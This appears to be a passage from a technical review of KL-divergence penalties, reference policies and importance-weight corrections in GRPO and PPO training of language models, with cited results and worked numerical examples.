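Zhang and Ba's main estimator is closer to that of Amini and colleagues. Calculating the exact KL at every token requires storing probabilities for the whole vocabulary, typically 130,000 to 260,000 tokens. They calculate it exactly for only the most probable tokens, 32 in most experiments, and sample one token to represent the rest. They also replace the frozen reference with a moving average of the policy's own recent weights. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine, and measured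 its average accuracy on seven datasets.

| Reference and penalty | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Frozen reference, k3 in the loss (GRPO) | 31.2 |
| Moving average, k3 in the loss | 34.8 |
| Moving average, KL(π‖π_ref) from the top tokens | 36.4 |
| The same, with a term that spreads probability to other tokens | 42.5 |
| Moving average, KL(π_ref‖π) from the top tokens | 42.3 |

These results complicate the case for the correct gradient. With the more precise estimator, the reversed direction did much better than KL(π‖π_ref) until Zhang and Ba added the term that spreads probability. They conclude that the reversed direction helps by keeping the policy's choices varied.

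They also argue for penalizing each token separately, because the full gradient penalizes an early token for every divergence in a long chain of reasoning. Their evidence is that WARP, which uses a whole-text penalty and a moving reference, reached only 10.6 percent accuracy. But WARP may differ from GRPO in other ways, and the comparison conflicts with Shah and colleagues' finding that the full gradient did best.

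*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason, specific to GRPO, why k1 in the reward may fail. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all four responses in a group are correct, with a reward of 1, and have log ratios of 3, 4, 5 and 6 nats. Without a penalty in the reward, their advantages are zero. With β = 0.001, the rewards become 0.997, 0.996, 0.995 and 0.994, which normalize to advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Reducing β to one millionth would produce the same advantages. A group with two correct and two wrong answers has advantages of about 1 and −1, so the tiny penalty has as much influence as correctness.

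Shah and colleagues avoided this problem in their main experiments by using an advantage that isn't divided by the standard deviation. Yao and colleagues kept GRPO's normalization but calculated the advantages from the original rewards, then subtracted from each token's advantage β times the sum of the log ratios from that token onward. In their main experiment with a large model, this made it more likely that at least one of 16 attempts at a mathematics problem was correct, and the policy drifted less than it did with the usual penalty in the loss.

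Most of these language model experiments used tasks with checkable answers or imitation of another model. Amini and colleagues trained against a learned reward, the score of a sentiment classifier, but they tracked only that score and the KL. The experiments show that the estimator affects stability and performance, but they don't measure how well each penalty limits exploitation of a learned reward model. The theoretical reason to prefer KL(π‖π_ref) is strongest when the reward is learned.

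### The rollout policy logs its actions

PPO and GRPO use the rollout policy's probabilities as propensities. They calculate the ratio ρ = π/π_old for each token and maximize the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ),

where A is the advantage and clip moves ρ to the nearest end of the range if it lies outside. With ε = 0.2, once a token from a good response has become 20 percent more likely than under π_old, its gradient becomes zero and training stops raising it. Similarly, training stops lowering a token from a bad response once its probability has fallen by 20 percent. The expression can never exceed the ordinary weighted advantage ρA, so it errs on the low side, much as London and Sandler's floor under the propensities does. However, the limits apply to one batch at a time. Over many batches, a policy can move any distance from where it started.

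The KL estimate also depends on which policy sampled the tokens. After the first update on a batch, π differs from π_old, and the average of u = π_ref/π over the old samples is no longer exactly 1. k3 then has the wrong value as well as the wrong gradient. Multiplying k3 by ρ and differentiating through ρ corrects both, by the same algebra as Zhang and Ba's factor r. This correction, which DeepSeek adopted for V3.2, uses ratios for single tokens, so it doesn't account for how likely each policy was to write the preceding text. Amini and colleagues' version does, but it requires a weight for the whole text.

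Liu (2026), in *The Issue of Data Drifting in PPO*, works out what happens when the denominator of the ratio is not the policy that produced the data. In this analysis, training maximizes the average of

A w − β(w ln w − w + 1), with w = π/π_ref,

over actions sampled from π_data. If π_data is π_ref, the penalty is an ordinary KL and the optimum is the familiar exponential formula. Otherwise, the optimum is

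π_new = π_ref exp( (A − λ π_ref/π_data)/β ),

where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. λ is positive or zero if the advantages average zero under π_ref, so the result favors actions that are common in the data.

Suppose π_ref gives A and B equal probability, their advantages are 1 and −1, and β = 1. The correct optimum gives A a probability of 88 percent. Treating π_ref as the logging policy changes this to 95.5 percent if A makes up 80 percent of the data, and to 84 percent if A makes up 20 percent. The advantages are correct in all three cases, so the error comes entirely from using the wrong logging policy.

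Liu removes the bias by training an additional function that absorbs the normalization, which eliminates λ. A developer can also put the true propensities in the denominator when they are available, as they are for rollouts.

### When two programs disagree about the same model

Even for fresh rollouts, the probability in the denominator may not be the one that generated the token, because of the mismatch between generating and training software described in the first section. Let π_gen be the probability that the generating software used. If the training software recomputes π_old, the correct weight for a token splits into two factors:

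π/π_gen = (π/π_old) × (π_old/π_gen).

PPO's ratio contains only π/π_old, which equals 1 for every token at the first update on a batch, so clipping has no effect at that update. But if a token's recomputed log probability is 1 higher than the one from the generating software, the ratio is missing a factor of e, or about 2.7. Liu's analysis covers this situation, in which the denominator is the recomputed π_old but the data come from the generating software.

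The usual fix is to record π_gen during generation and multiply each token's update by the missing factor, up to a cap. With a cap of 2, the factor of 2.7 becomes 2. Like the floor τ, the cap lowers variance but adds some bias. Multiplying the factors over a whole response would also correct for the preceding text, but it brings back the problem of exploding whole-text weights. Some developers therefore work token by token, or discard responses whose combined factor is extreme. All of these corrections are less necessary when the two programs' calculations agree more closely.

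### Where the penalty remains in use

Developers still usually penalize KL from a reference when the reward is learned, but many have dropped the penalty when training on checkable answers. Shah and colleagues report that the developers of DAPO, a variant of GRPO, argue against the penalty because it restricts exploration and requires extra memory. They also report that the training library Prime-RL seems to have removed the KL term from its loss. In their own experiment on predicting what programs do, they got their best results without a penalty.

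A KL penalty is still necessary for stability in some training on checkable answers. Zhang and Ba found that training all of a model's weights required a small penalty to prevent collapse. Shah and colleagues found a penalty useful when responses came from a policy several updates old. On an arithmetic puzzle, training was unstable without a penalty, but adding either k1 to the reward or k3 to the loss, at a strength of only 0.005, kept it stable. They note that regularly resetting the reference to the current policy can close the performance gap between runs with and without a penalty. Zhang and Ba's reference also moves with the policy. A moving reference of either kind doesn't keep the policy close to the responses that a reward model was trained on, but this matters less when a program checks the answers.

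Developers may also want to preserve a model's other abilities. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the loss of earlier abilities closely tracked KL(π_ref‖π), where π_ref is the original model and π is the tuned one (R² = 0.96). GRPO's penalty, k3 in the loss, penalizes the KL in this direction. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, k3 in the loss kept this divergence lower than k1 in the reward did, but the models trained with k3 still scored worse on physics, chemistry and biology.
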